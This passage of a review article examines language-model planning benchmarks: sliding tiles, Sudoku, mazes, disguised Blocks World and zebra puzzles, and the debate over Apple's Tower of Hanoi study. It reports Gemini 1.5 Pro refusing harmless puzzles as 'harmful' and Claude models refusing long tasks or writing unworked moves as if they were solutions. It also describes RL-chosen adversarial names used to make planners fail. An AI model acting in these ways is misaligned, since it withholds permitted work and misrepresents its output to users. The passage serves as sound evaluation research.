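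Oddly, though, GPT-5-Thinking solved 30% of the puzzles without this help and none with it. When the model wrote out a whole solution, it could refer back to its plan and the positions it had considered. Under the new procedure, it chose each move without access to the earlier boards. The prompt mentioned its last move, so it could avoid undoing that one, but it couldn't check whether it was returning to an older position. The shortest loop that doesn't involve undoing a move takes 12 moves, in which the same three tiles go round one corner of the board. At the end of the loop, the model is given the same board as at the start and is likely to make the same choice again.

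The test's rules also made backtracking nearly impossible. The quickest way to correct a wrong move is to undo it, but returning to an earlier board counted as a loop and ended the run, so a single mistake could be enough to fail. A model that made a good move 90% of the time would complete a 20-move solution without a mistake only 12% of the time.

GPT-5-mini's results are better evidence of weak planning. In 68% of its runs, it used up all its moves without repeating a board. On average, it made 47 valid moves, which brought the tiles only about six squares closer, in total, to their proper places. But even this result shows how well a model chooses single moves without a memory, and is weak evidence of how well it can search when it has room to write the search down.

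### Sudoku and mazes in April and October 2026

Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, tested newer models on three harder sets of puzzles. Sudoku-Extreme contains ordinary 9 × 9 Sudokus, chosen because a standard solver needs to guess to complete them. Snowflake Sudoku uses the digits 1 to 6 on a layout of joined hexagons. Maze-Hard contains 30 × 30 mazes whose shortest route is at least 110 steps.

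In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 each tried 200 puzzles from each set and solved none. In October, three newer models tried 50 from each set.

| Model | Sudoku-Extreme | Snowflake | Maze-Hard | Average tokens per Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68% | 100% | 26% | 28,336 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 100% | 26% | 50,794 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 96% | 12% | 18,797 |

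The prompts were the same in April and October, but the settings may have differed. In October, the models ran at a "high" reasoning setting, with limits of 100,000 tokens and one hour per puzzle. Davis and colleagues don't report these settings for April, so the earlier models may have had fewer tokens or less time to reason.

The Snowflake puzzles also differed between April and October. For October, the researchers kept only puzzles on which a simple solver has to guess at least once, and the October models still solved almost all of them, using only 2,300 to 3,800 tokens on average. The April puzzles came from an earlier generator, and some had extra digits filled in, which makes them easier. It would be surprising if three leading models, including GPT-5.4, could not solve any of 200 such puzzles. A restricted reasoning budget or a problem with the answer format seems more likely than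 a complete inability to search. The rise from 0% to 100% is therefore a poor measure of how much the models improved in six months.

Many of the October failures on Sudoku were unfinished attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the token limit on 14 of the 23 Sudokus it failed. Errors at the company providing access to the models caused 6 of GPT-6 Astra's 16 failures and 11 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 28, in some cases after most of an hour. Without these runs, the scores would be 75% for Opus, 77% for Astra and 56% for Sol. These figures are probably too high, because the hardest puzzles take longest and are the most likely to be left unfinished. Most of the wrong answers the models returned broke a rule of Sudoku, such as by repeating a digit within a row. The models had searched for solutions, but the search took a lot of computation and they did not always check the result.

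The models were much better at finding a way through a maze than their scores suggest. The prompt specified "a path" from start to goal, but only a shortest path counted as correct. Between 14 and 21 of each model's 50 answers reached the goal by a longer route. If these counted as correct, Opus and Astra would each score at least 54% and Sol at least 40%. Another 16 to 18 answers per model were badly formed grids, nearly always because of a copying slip that left one row with 29 characters instead of 30. Only a few answers went through a wall or failed to connect the start to the goal.

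### What a solver has to remember

Davis and colleagues' paper is mainly about a small neural network they built, which has 800,000 parameters. After training on 1,000 Sudokus, it solved every test puzzle in Sudoku-Extreme. The network is part of an explicit search. It keeps a list of the digits still possible in each cell and removes those it can rule out. If it gets stuck, it guesses a digit, and if it detects a contradiction, it starts the puzzle again.

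For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned a language model about 1,000 times as large, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to write the finished grid directly, without reasoning. It solved none of 256 Sudokus, even with 32 attempts at each. When only one or two random cells were blank, a version trained on such grids solved about 98% at the first attempt, but with 32 blank cells the figure was 9%. So making a model larger does not, by itself, make up for a lack of search. However, the comparison puts the language model at a disadvantage, because it could not write down intermediate steps.

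An experiment with the small network shows why a search needs a record of failed guesses. To avoid restarting the puzzle after every contradiction, the researchers tried returning only to the most recent guess. For a version of the network with less training, accuracy fell from 99.9% to 79.5%, because the program could make the same wrong guess again. When it also crossed out the digit that had failed, accuracy recovered to 99.0%. Similarly, the models in the eight-puzzle experiment could return to an earlier position but had no record of what they had already tried there.

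### Mazes with unexplained switches

A maze becomes harder when the solver has to walk through it and discover how its doors and gates work. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) tested this with 50 mazes, shown to the models as pictures from above. A model chose one action at a time, such as turning, moving forward or picking something up. It received the goal and the available actions, but no explanation of what the objects in the maze did.

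GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of the 15 mazes without a switch, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 7. Neither solved any of the other 35, in which the model had to stand on a switch and operate it to open a gate somewhere else. Astra tried 63 times to pick up a switch and 66 times to open a gate directly, but never operated a switch while standing on it. A search can only find a solution if the solver knows what its moves do, so these failures reflect trouble learning the rules more than trouble searching.

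Opus seems to have followed a rule it remembered from MiniGrid, the well-known software on which the researchers built their mazes. In MiniGrid, an agent picks up objects from the next square, but this maze required it to stand on the key. Opus tried to pick up a key from the next square 570 times, and only 7 times while standing on it. All eight of its failures in mazes without switches ended with it repeatedly trying to pick up a key from the next square.

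Astra usually failed by wandering around squares it had already visited. In the last 30 steps before a failure, it typically visited only seven squares, none of them new. The researchers attribute this to poor memory of visited squares. But the model had little record of where it had been, since each request contained only the current picture, the three before it and a summary of events such as opening a door. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model failed to draw the right conclusion or lacked information about earlier steps.

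The pictures also made the mazes harder. In preliminary tests, three older models each tried 15 other mazes. They succeeded in 27 of 45 attempts when a text described the current state alongside the picture, but in only 5 when they had to rely on the picture. The researchers chose the harder version for the main test to see whether models could work out the effects of their actions by comparing pictures. Choosing one action at a time did help in these tests, since the models succeeded in only 11 of 45 attempts when they had to give the whole sequence at once.

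Explaining the rules didn't help the older models, which succeeded in 25 of 45 attempts with an explanation of every mechanism and in 27 without one. Not knowing the rules may therefore not be the only obstacle in the mazes with switches. Astra and Opus 5.5 never had the rules explained or the state described in text, so it is unclear how many of the 35 mazes they could have solved with that information.

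## Disguised puzzles: Blocks World and zebra grids with the names changed

Blocks World is a standard puzzle in research on automated planning. The solver knows all the rules from the start and has to rearrange blocks that stand on a table, alone or in stacks. It can pick up a block from the table, put one down on the table, unstack one from another block, or stack one on another. It can hold only one block at a time and can't move a block that has another on top of it.

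*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a test for language models. In one problem, a yellow block is on an orange one, a red block is on a blue one, and the orange block has to end up on the red one. The table shows the shortest plan, first in plain words and then in "Mystery" form, which replaces the usual words with misleading ones and calls the orange, red and yellow blocks objects a, b and c.

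| Step | Plain | Mystery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack yellow from orange | Feast c from a |
| 2 | Put down yellow | Succumb c |
| 3 | Pick up orange | Attack a |
| 4 | Stack orange on red | Overcome a from b |

The words that describe the blocks change too. "On top of" becomes "craves", so the goal is for object a to crave object b. A block on the table has "planet", a block with nothing on it has "province", an empty hand is "harmony", and holding a block is "pain". The solver can attack an object only if it has planet and province and there is harmony, and attacking it causes pain.

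A classical planner is a program that searches for a plan using a formal description of the rules. It treats the names as labels, so the two versions are the same problem to it. Drew McDermott introduced disguised problems at the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing planners were general. For a language model, the disguise removes whatever help came from the meaning of "pick up".

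### From GPT-4 to o1

The main test set has 600 problems, each with three to five blocks and solvable in 2 to 16 steps. The GPT-4 scores below come from *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), and most of the others come from *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024). None of the prompts included a worked example.

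| Solver | Plain | Mystery | Random strings as names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 0% | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% | not reported |
| o1-mini | 56.6% | 19.1% | 3.5% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |
| Fast Downward (a classical planner) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4 did slightly better on the Mystery problems when given a worked example or prompted to use a chain of thought, but it never got more than 9% of them right. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to attempt them, on the grounds that answering would be harmful.

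o1-preview improved on the best earlier model in the table by 35 percentage points on the plain problems and by 52 on the Mystery ones. It still lost nearly half its score when the names changed. The same happened in Logistics, a puzzle about delivering packages by truck and plane. There, o1-preview's score fell from 94% to 52% with random names, as Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) report in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*.

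o1-preview also did much worse on larger problems. It solved 97.8% of the small plain problems, but only 23.6% of 110 plain problems with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps. A constant error rate per step can't explain this drop. Even if every small problem had taken just 2 steps, 97.8% success on them would imply about 64% on 40-step problems. The model may have reached a limit on reasoning tokens, though, since the number it used levelled off on longer problems.

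### Approximate retrieval and the external checker

Kambhampati and his colleagues concluded from results like GPT-4's that language models plan by "approximate retrieval". They argued that renaming the actions wouldn't have mattered if GPT-4 had worked out its plans from the stated rules. Since its success disappeared with the familiar names, they reasoned, it must have depended on patterns associated with those names.

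In a small experiment, *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) tested a model trained to solve planning problems with ordinary names. The model solved no Blocks World problems when the names were changed. It often wrote actions from the original puzzle, such as "put down object 1", instead of the renamed ones.

Kambhampati's remedy, which he calls LLM-Modulo, is to have the model propose plans and a separate program check them. The program can reject bad plans, but the model still has to produce a good one. Valmeekam and colleagues tried this on problems that GPT-4 had failed, with up to 15 rounds of feedback on what was wrong with each plan. GPT-4 then solved 41 of 50 plain problems but only 5 of 50 Mystery ones.

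After testing o1, Valmeekam and colleagues partly changed their view, writing that o1, unlike earlier models, seemed to have been trained as an "approximate reasoner". They still wanted a checker, because nothing guarantees that o1's plans are correct. They made 100 plain problems impossible by adding a condition to the goal. o1-preview recognised only 27 of them as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. When the names were random strings, it also wrongly declared 11.5% of solvable problems impossible. A plan checker would have rejected the 54 plans for impossible problems, but it can't show that a problem has no solution, because that requires a planner that can search every possibility.

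Running 100 problems cost about $42 with o1-preview and $1.80 with GPT-4, while Fast Downward solved each one in about a quarter of a second on a personal computer.

### Newer models against classical planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used much harder problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains, including Blocks World with up to 477 blocks, and made disguised copies in which random strings replaced every name. The models had one attempt at each problem and no tools. The planners used for comparison had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory. Any valid plan counted, however long. The results now include Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out in 2026.

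| Solver | Plain (of 360) | Disguised (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu and DecStar won tracks of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat them on the plain problems and nearly matched Scorpion Maidu on the disguised ones. It solved 14 fewer problems when they were disguised, but this drop may be partly chance, since Gemini 3 Pro solved four more Blocks World problems disguised than plain.

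A model could still be using its memory if it recognises the disguised puzzle. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it consistently recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, including Blocks World and the box-pushing game Sokoban. It never recognised the other four. With the disguise, the number of problems it solved fell by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition had kept its score up, the score should have fallen more in the domains it didn't recognise.

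These results are very hard to explain as retrieval of stored plans, but models could be retrieving a method instead. In Blocks World, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. This always works and needs no search, so a model that knows the method can solve very large problems if it keeps track of the blocks. One could call this approximate retrieval too, but under that definition, approximate retrieval would no longer imply that a model will fail when the names change.

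The models did worse where no such method was available. In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 plain Sokoban problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. The gap was wider in Rovers, which involves coordinating several planetary vehicles. Gemini solved 16 of those problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

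Corrêa and colleagues think classical planners still have a decisive advantage when only the shortest plan counts. That may not be true of Blocks World, where Gemini 3 Pro outdid the planners in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*. The planners still need far less computing power, typically seconds on one processor core, while the models need large clusters of specialised chips.

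### Zebra puzzles with the zebra removed

Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, applied the same idea to logic grids. Their benchmark, Mystery-Zebra, has 4,290 puzzles. Forty are the famous "Zebra" and "Einstein" puzzles with 19 variants of each, and the other 4,250 are new.

Each famous puzzle has five houses and five categories, such as drinks and pets. One variant only rephrases the clues. Others replace between one and five of the categories, for example by turning drinks into hobbies. The rest keep the categories but replace every item in them, so a yellow house might become azure. All the variants keep the original logic. The score is the share of cells filled in correctly, and random guessing would get 20%.

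GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were nearly perfect on the original Einstein puzzle. As Beyer and Reed replaced more categories, the models' scores fell, reaching close to 20% when all five were replaced. Replacing items within a category, such as yellow with azure, had the same effect. DeepSeek-R1 did well until more than two categories had changed. In partly disguised puzzles, it filled in the unchanged rows perfectly and made its errors in the changed ones. A solver recalling the published solution would produce this pattern, but one working from the clues probably wouldn't, because the clues link the rows together.

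Most models did better on the Zebra puzzle after Beyer and Reed rephrased it, so unfamiliar phrasing was not the main problem. The new names, such as azure, weren't strange either. The open models found the disguised puzzles about as hard as new puzzles of the same size. The models had therefore scored high on the originals by remembering the answers, and could do little without them.

The new puzzles come in 42 sizes and 12 difficulty levels, which depend on how much the clues reveal. For example, "A is somewhere to the right of B" is a harder clue than one that fixes a position. Beyer and Reed tested only open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on these puzzles. The best, Llama 3.3 70B, filled in 57% of cells correctly at the easiest level and 31% at the hardest. Across all the models, accuracy correlated much more strongly with the number of houses (−0.70) than with the type of clue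 (−0.17).

This experiment used only three versions of each kind of disguise, and that is where a larger sample matters most. DeepSeek-R1 was the only reasoning model tested, and its results were unstable. It had some method for solving such grids, because it solved some new ones of this size or larger in *ZebraLogic*.

### Are strange names just harder to read?

A model can score lower on disguised puzzles even if it was not remembering answers to the originals. Random strings usually split into more tokens than ordinary words, and the solver has to keep track of what renamed actions such as "feast" mean while planning. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning on disguised problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, so it may have failed some of them because it ran out of tokens.

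If length were the main difficulty, random strings should be harder than misleading words. They were for o1-preview, but its random-string problems also used a different prompt format. Other experiments found the opposite. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) tested how well models could track the state of 35 games over several moves. Disguising the rules lowered scores only mildly, and dictionary words lowered them more than random strings did. In *EvoPlan* (2026), Qwen3-32B found a Blocks World test with misleading English words harder than one with gibberish.

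The meaning of the substituted words strongly affects how well a model does. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, tested QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on 300 four-block problems under 15 sets of disguised names. It solved 96% of the plain problems and between 5% and 47% of the disguised ones, depending on the names. It did worst when the new words described a different coherent activity, such as planting and harvesting, and better when they were an incoherent mixture. Random strings were an exception, because the model recognised Blocks World and solved the problems with about 2,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 15,000 to 20,000. The researchers suspect that it had seen a similar disguise in training.

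They also changed the model's internal activity while it was reading the disguised names. Adding random noise in the early layers improved accuracy, presumably because it weakened the words' usual meanings. Noise probably wouldn't help if the problem were the length of the text. As the model reasoned, its internal representations of "attack" and of the equivalent words in other disguises grew more alike. Inserting these later representations near the start of a new attempt also raised accuracy, by up to 10 points for some sets of names. So the model was gradually forming representations of what the actions did that depended less on their names.

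*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) kept the problems fixed and changed only the share of names replaced. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, solved 27 of 40 Blocks World problems with plain names, 19 with half the names replaced and 16 with all replaced. The paper goes too far in attributing the whole drop to the loss of meaning. Longer text could have contributed, because the researchers replaced the names with meaningless strings and limited answers to 2,048 tokens.

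Names chosen to make models fail can lower accuracy far more than random ones. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, used reinforcement learning to train a small model to pick such names. With plain names, DeepSeek-R1 solved 83% of problems that involved fetching a key and unlocking a door. It solved 73% with random English words and only 14% with the chosen names. In Blocks World, the figures were 89%, 56% and 33%. Obadinma and Zhu used a conventional solver to confirm that every problem could still be solved.

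DeepSeek-R1 could usually work out what the names meant when Obadinma and Zhu asked it to, and it planned well after translating a problem back into ordinary words. It could therefore translate and plan separately, but had trouble doing both together. GPT-4 had similar trouble in 2024, solving only 10% of Mystery problems even with the translation in its prompt. This supports the idea that disguises make the problems harder by adding extra work. Recall could still play a part, though, because translating a problem makes it familiar again.

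People might struggle with these disguises too. Valmeekam and colleagues gave 50 people one Blocks World problem each, and 39 found a valid plan, but all the problems were in plain words. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) offers the closest comparison. It restated number series and other questions in more convoluted but logically equivalent forms. Two human evaluators averaged up to 99% on both versions, while the scores of reasoning models fell by roughly 20% to 30%. However, those questions kept their ordinary vocabulary, so they didn't test whether people can keep track of renamed terms, such as "pain" for holding a block.

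## Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing: the Apple study and the dispute over it

Disguised puzzles change a puzzle's wording but not its size. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple instead kept the wording of four puzzles the same and made them steadily larger. The reasoning models they tested did well up to a certain size and then failed completely. The study drew newspaper coverage and a lot of criticism. A revised version from November 2025 drops some of the tests and answers the main objections.

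The researchers turned to puzzles because scores on mathematics competitions were hard to interpret. Reasoning models had a bigger lead over conventional ones on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 AIME, although people scored higher on the 2025 problems. The newer problems may have needed more reasoning, or the older ones may have leaked into the training data. The puzzles could be enlarged one piece at a time without changing the rules.

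### Four puzzles of adjustable size

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, with n discs stacked on the first peg in order of size. The solver has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The standard solution is recursive, which means that it solves the puzzle by solving smaller copies of it:

1. Use this method to move the top n − 1 discs to the second peg.
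2. Move the largest disc to the third peg.
3. Use this method again to move the n − 1 discs onto it.

If M(n) is the number of moves for n discs, then

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1.

One disc takes 1 move, two take 3, three take 7, and n discs take 2ⁿ − 1. Each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the solution, but a solver who knows the method never has to guess or backtrack.

Checker Jumping starts with n red checkers on the left of a row, n blue ones on the right and one empty space between them. The two colours have to change places. A checker can only move forwards, either by sliding into the empty space or by jumping into it over one checker of the other colour. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor can be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The fourth puzzle was a version of Blocks World with three stacks.

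| Puzzle | What n counts | Moves in the shortest solution | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Discs | 2ⁿ − 1 | About 8 discs (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Checkers of each colour | (n + 1)² − 1 | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Pairs | 11 for three pairs | About 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Blocks | Roughly proportional to n | About 30 blocks |

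Most of the experiments compared two versions of the same model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran with and without extended thinking, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was paired with DeepSeek-V3, the conventional model it is based on. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt and no ability to run code. A program checked every move, and any valid solution counted, even if it was longer than necessary.

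### Three ranges of difficulty

The conventional models matched or beat the reasoning models on the smallest puzzles and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did clearly better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on the largest. Claude with thinking was nearly perfect with five discs. It succeeded in somewhat under 80% of its attempts with seven discs and almost none with eight, as Gary Marcus pointed out in Communications of the ACM.

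Models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, until the puzzles neared the size at which the models began to fail. Beyond that point they wrote less, although most were far below the token limit. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took this decline as a sign of a fundamental limit on how well these models can use extra computation.

Claude's written reasoning also changed with puzzle size. On easy puzzles it often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. With two discs, it found the three-move solution and then repeated it six times. Some of the repetition was reasonable caution, because Claude had noticed an apparent misprint in the description of the goal. On medium-sized puzzles the correct solution tended to appear late, after several wrong ones, and on the largest it never appeared.

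In its attempt at River Crossing with two pairs, Claude could state the rule correctly but didn't apply it reliably. The solution takes only five crossings, so length doesn't explain the failure. Claude first considered sending both actors across. It rejected this because an actor who came back would meet the other actor's agent, but that is allowed, since the actor's own agent would also be there. The puzzle can be solved from this first move. After wrongly finding two more violations of the same kind, Claude chose a plan in which the third crossing leaves one actor with the wrong agent, and it declared that no rule had been broken.

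### When the prompt included the algorithm

Shojaee and colleagues then added pseudocode for the recursive Tower of Hanoi method to the prompt. The models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The researchers found this surprising, because following a method should take much less computation than discovering one. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the study's two lead authors, told Marcus that the models' process is "not logical and intelligent".

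This makes it unlikely that the models failed because they chose a bad method. But Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, argued that the models already knew the method, which would make the result less surprising. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses. If a model knows the algorithm but makes mistakes in carrying it out, telling it the algorithm again won't help.

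Shojaee and colleagues replied that supplying an algorithm also didn't help with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle. But the pseudocode for that puzzle consists of trying each possible move in turn and backtracking when stuck. A model following it still has to search for the solution, so the experiment didn't reduce the task to carrying out prescribed steps. A fairer test would supply a rule that gives the right move in every position. *LEAD* (2026) provides the optimal strategy for both puzzles and has the model write out the position after each move, so one can tell a wrong move from a wrongly tracked position.

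### Were the solutions too long to write out?

A model with a limit of 64,000 tokens can't write out a solution that needs more. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) estimates that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens. At that rate, a 12-disc solution needs about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disc solution needs about 82,000, which exceeds the limit. The original study included puzzles with more than 12 discs.

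Lawsen's comment, written mostly by Claude Opus, was the most widely shared reply to the Apple study. The Decoder reported that Lawsen had meant it as a joke and found its success "kind of scary". Kellogg (2025) quotes Lawsen calling it "obvious satire" but points out that it identified real problems with the study. Each of its arguments therefore has to be judged separately.

The argument about length explains the failures on the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues have removed those with more than 12 discs. It doesn't explain the failures with eight discs, where the solution needs only about 2,600 tokens. An early version of Lawsen's comment seemed to explain these failures too, because it assumed that models write out the whole list of moves again at every step, which would use up the limit at six or seven discs. Readers pointed out that models don't do this, and Lawsen corrected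 the calculation. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) also put the limit at about 13 discs in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, but they wrongly said that this was where the models failed.

Shojaee and colleagues have a stronger reply. If a model had only run out of space, the moves it wrote before stopping would be correct. But in the revised study, the first wrong move with eight discs typically came near move 40 or 50 of 255. With ten discs, it came at around move 100 of 1,023.

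A model may also avoid writing out a full solution because of its length. When Chan repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with nine or more discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then listed wrong moves in the required format without working them out. Claude Opus 4 often refused to try. Lawsen cites another replication in which a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

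Not working through every move is a good explanation of why models wrote less on larger puzzles, since skipping a thousand moves takes fewer tokens than listing them. Chan called this behaviour evidence of good judgment. Shojaee and colleagues analysed only answers in the required format, which would have excluded plain refusals but not careless lists of moves like the ones Chan saw. However, Chan saw this behaviour only with nine or more discs, so it may not explain the failures with eight.

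Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested the effect of length more directly in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025). They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position of the discs and asked for only the next few moves, so no single answer had to be long. They repeated this from each new position until the model solved the puzzle or made a mistake. In ten trials at each size from three to ten discs, the model still failed consistently from about eight discs.

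The researchers concluded that the failures came partly from a limit on what the models could work out and partly from restrictions on output. But dividing the task into short requests doesn't reduce the number of moves that have to be right. If each request asks for five moves and the model gets 95% of requests right, it will finish the eight-disc puzzle, which takes 51 requests, only 7% of the time. The procedure also removes the model's record of its plan, so it has to work out the direction of the recursion again from each new position. The experiment therefore rules out long answers as the only cause, but it doesn't show whether the remaining failures were slips or signs of a deeper problem.

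In a second arrangement, two copies of Gemini took turns proposing moves to each other. This worked much worse, and trouble started at four discs. The copies usually made legal moves but went back and forth between the same positions, much as models did in the sliding-tile experiment.

### River crossings that nobody could solve

The most embarrassing objection was that some of the study's River Crossing puzzles have no solution. For four or more pairs, the study used a boat that holds three people, which is enough for five pairs to cross but not six. The study counted every answer to the impossible puzzles as a failure.

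The revised study leaves out puzzles with six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues maintain that this doesn't affect their main finding, because most models already failed with three pairs. The three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 crossings, and the first mistake typically came at the fourth. The same models could make about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, so Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few examples of River Crossing.

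The puzzle with three pairs and a two-person boat is well known under other names, such as "jealous husbands". Chan found that models did much better when the prompt used one of the familiar names, and that they sometimes gave the right answer after reasoning that had failed to find it. This looks like recall of a published solution. The failures with actors and agents are therefore more informative, because they show what the models could do when they didn't recognise the puzzle. Unlike the Tower of Hanoi, which follows a fixed pattern, this puzzle requires search. At one point, for instance, two people have to come back even though only four have reached the far side.

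Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test using only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with a two-person boat, so not every reasoning model in mid-2025 failed with three pairs. It also reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It had its lowest success rate and used the most tokens on the puzzle with five pairs and a three-person boat.

The success with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because a boat for four allows a simple repeating solution. Two pairs cross together and one pair brings the boat back. Nobody is separated from their agent, so no rule is broken, and repeating these two trips gets 100 pairs across in 197 crossings. Once a model finds this pattern, it needs no further search. With five pairs and a boat for three, there are few valid solutions and no such simple pattern. A puzzle's size is therefore a poor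 guide to its difficulty. The larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles mostly test execution, while the small river crossings test search and rule-checking.

### Can slips explain the collapse?

Khan and colleagues calculate that a model with 99.99% accuracy per move would finish a 13-disc puzzle only 44% of the time, and they criticise Apple for not comparing its results with such a baseline.

Shojaee and colleagues considered a narrower version of this objection, that the failures come from choosing tokens at random. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely token, and it failed with eight discs. With the usual random choice, it had solved 18.2% of attempts with eight discs and failed completely only with nine. They conclude that randomness isn't the main cause of the failures and may even help.

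This test is weaker than it looks because there is only one eight-disc Tower of Hanoi, and a model at temperature zero gives nearly the same answer to it every time. The result therefore amounts to roughly one attempt, which a model that succeeds 18% of the time will usually fail. Temperature zero also doesn't prevent slips, because if the model's most likely next token is wrong, it will make that mistake every time.

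The formula for independent slips gives a better test. If Claude solves seven discs 80% of the time, it should solve eight about 64% of the time, but it solved almost none. By the same formula, the failed attempts with eight discs should first go wrong at around move 120 on average, but they went wrong at around move 40 or 50.

The mismatch is more striking because the two puzzles begin the same way. To move eight discs, the solver first moves the top seven to the second peg, which takes the same 127 moves as the seven-disc puzzle, with two pegs swapped. Claude could usually write this sequence without a mistake when it was the whole puzzle, but not when it was the first half of a larger one. A constant error rate per move can't explain that. DeepSeek-R1's results are easier to reconcile with a constant rate. At such a rate, a model that solves 18.2% of eight-disc puzzles should solve about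 3% of nine-disc ones, so 25 failures in a row would not be surprising.

Shojaee and colleagues also point out that Claude sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 discs, although it got past move 100 with ten. If mistakes are independent, the first one should come at about the same point whatever the number of discs. The comparison is unusually direct because the correct solution for 12 discs begins with the same 1,023 moves as the solution for ten.

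Chance could still produce such a difference between individual attempts. If a model makes a mistake every 75 moves on average, nearly half of its attempts will go wrong before move 50 and about a quarter will get past move 100. Averages over 25 attempts at each size would rarely differ that much by chance, so the result is stronger evidence if it holds for typical attempts.

If the difference is real, something about the larger puzzle made Claude less accurate from the start. This doesn't show that Claude had no algorithm, since it carried one out well on smaller puzzles. The simplest explanation is the behaviour Chan saw, where Claude decides that a puzzle is too long and writes out moves without keeping track of the discs. Shojaee and colleagues also found that, on puzzles that both versions of a model failed, the version without thinking sometimes got further before its first mistake.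 That would be odd if the failures came from a lack of computation, but less odd if the thinking version had stopped trying.

Errors may also depend on one another. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, studied repetitive tasks such as reversing lists and found that independent slips fitted the results poorly. They suggest that small inaccuracies in attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to pick out the relevant earlier tokens, add up as the text gets longer. The model makes a mistake once the total passes a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: r, a rate of noise, and q, roughly the number of ways to go wrong. For a task of length c, if q is 2, the formula simplifies to

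accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

The table compares this with independent slips for a model that solves 80% of seven-disc puzzles.

| Discs | Independent slips | Accumulating error, with q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 80% | 80% |
| 8 | 64% | 33% |
| 9 | 41% | 10% |

Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on three reasoning models with about 200,000 prompts. It fitted well for most tasks, though it was systematically off in some cases and failed completely in one. They present it as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses, and it shows how accuracy can fall steeply without any sudden change in the model. But Claude's accuracy fell even more steeply, from nearly 80% to almost nothing, and accumulating error doesn't explain why the mistakes came earlier in the eight-disc puzzle than the seven-disc results would suggest.

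### Does writing a program count as reasoning?

The models in the Apple study had to write out every move. Lawsen instead asked several models for a Lua program that would print the solution for 15 discs. The models were nearly always right and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Writing out the 32,767 moves would have taken more than 300,000 tokens.

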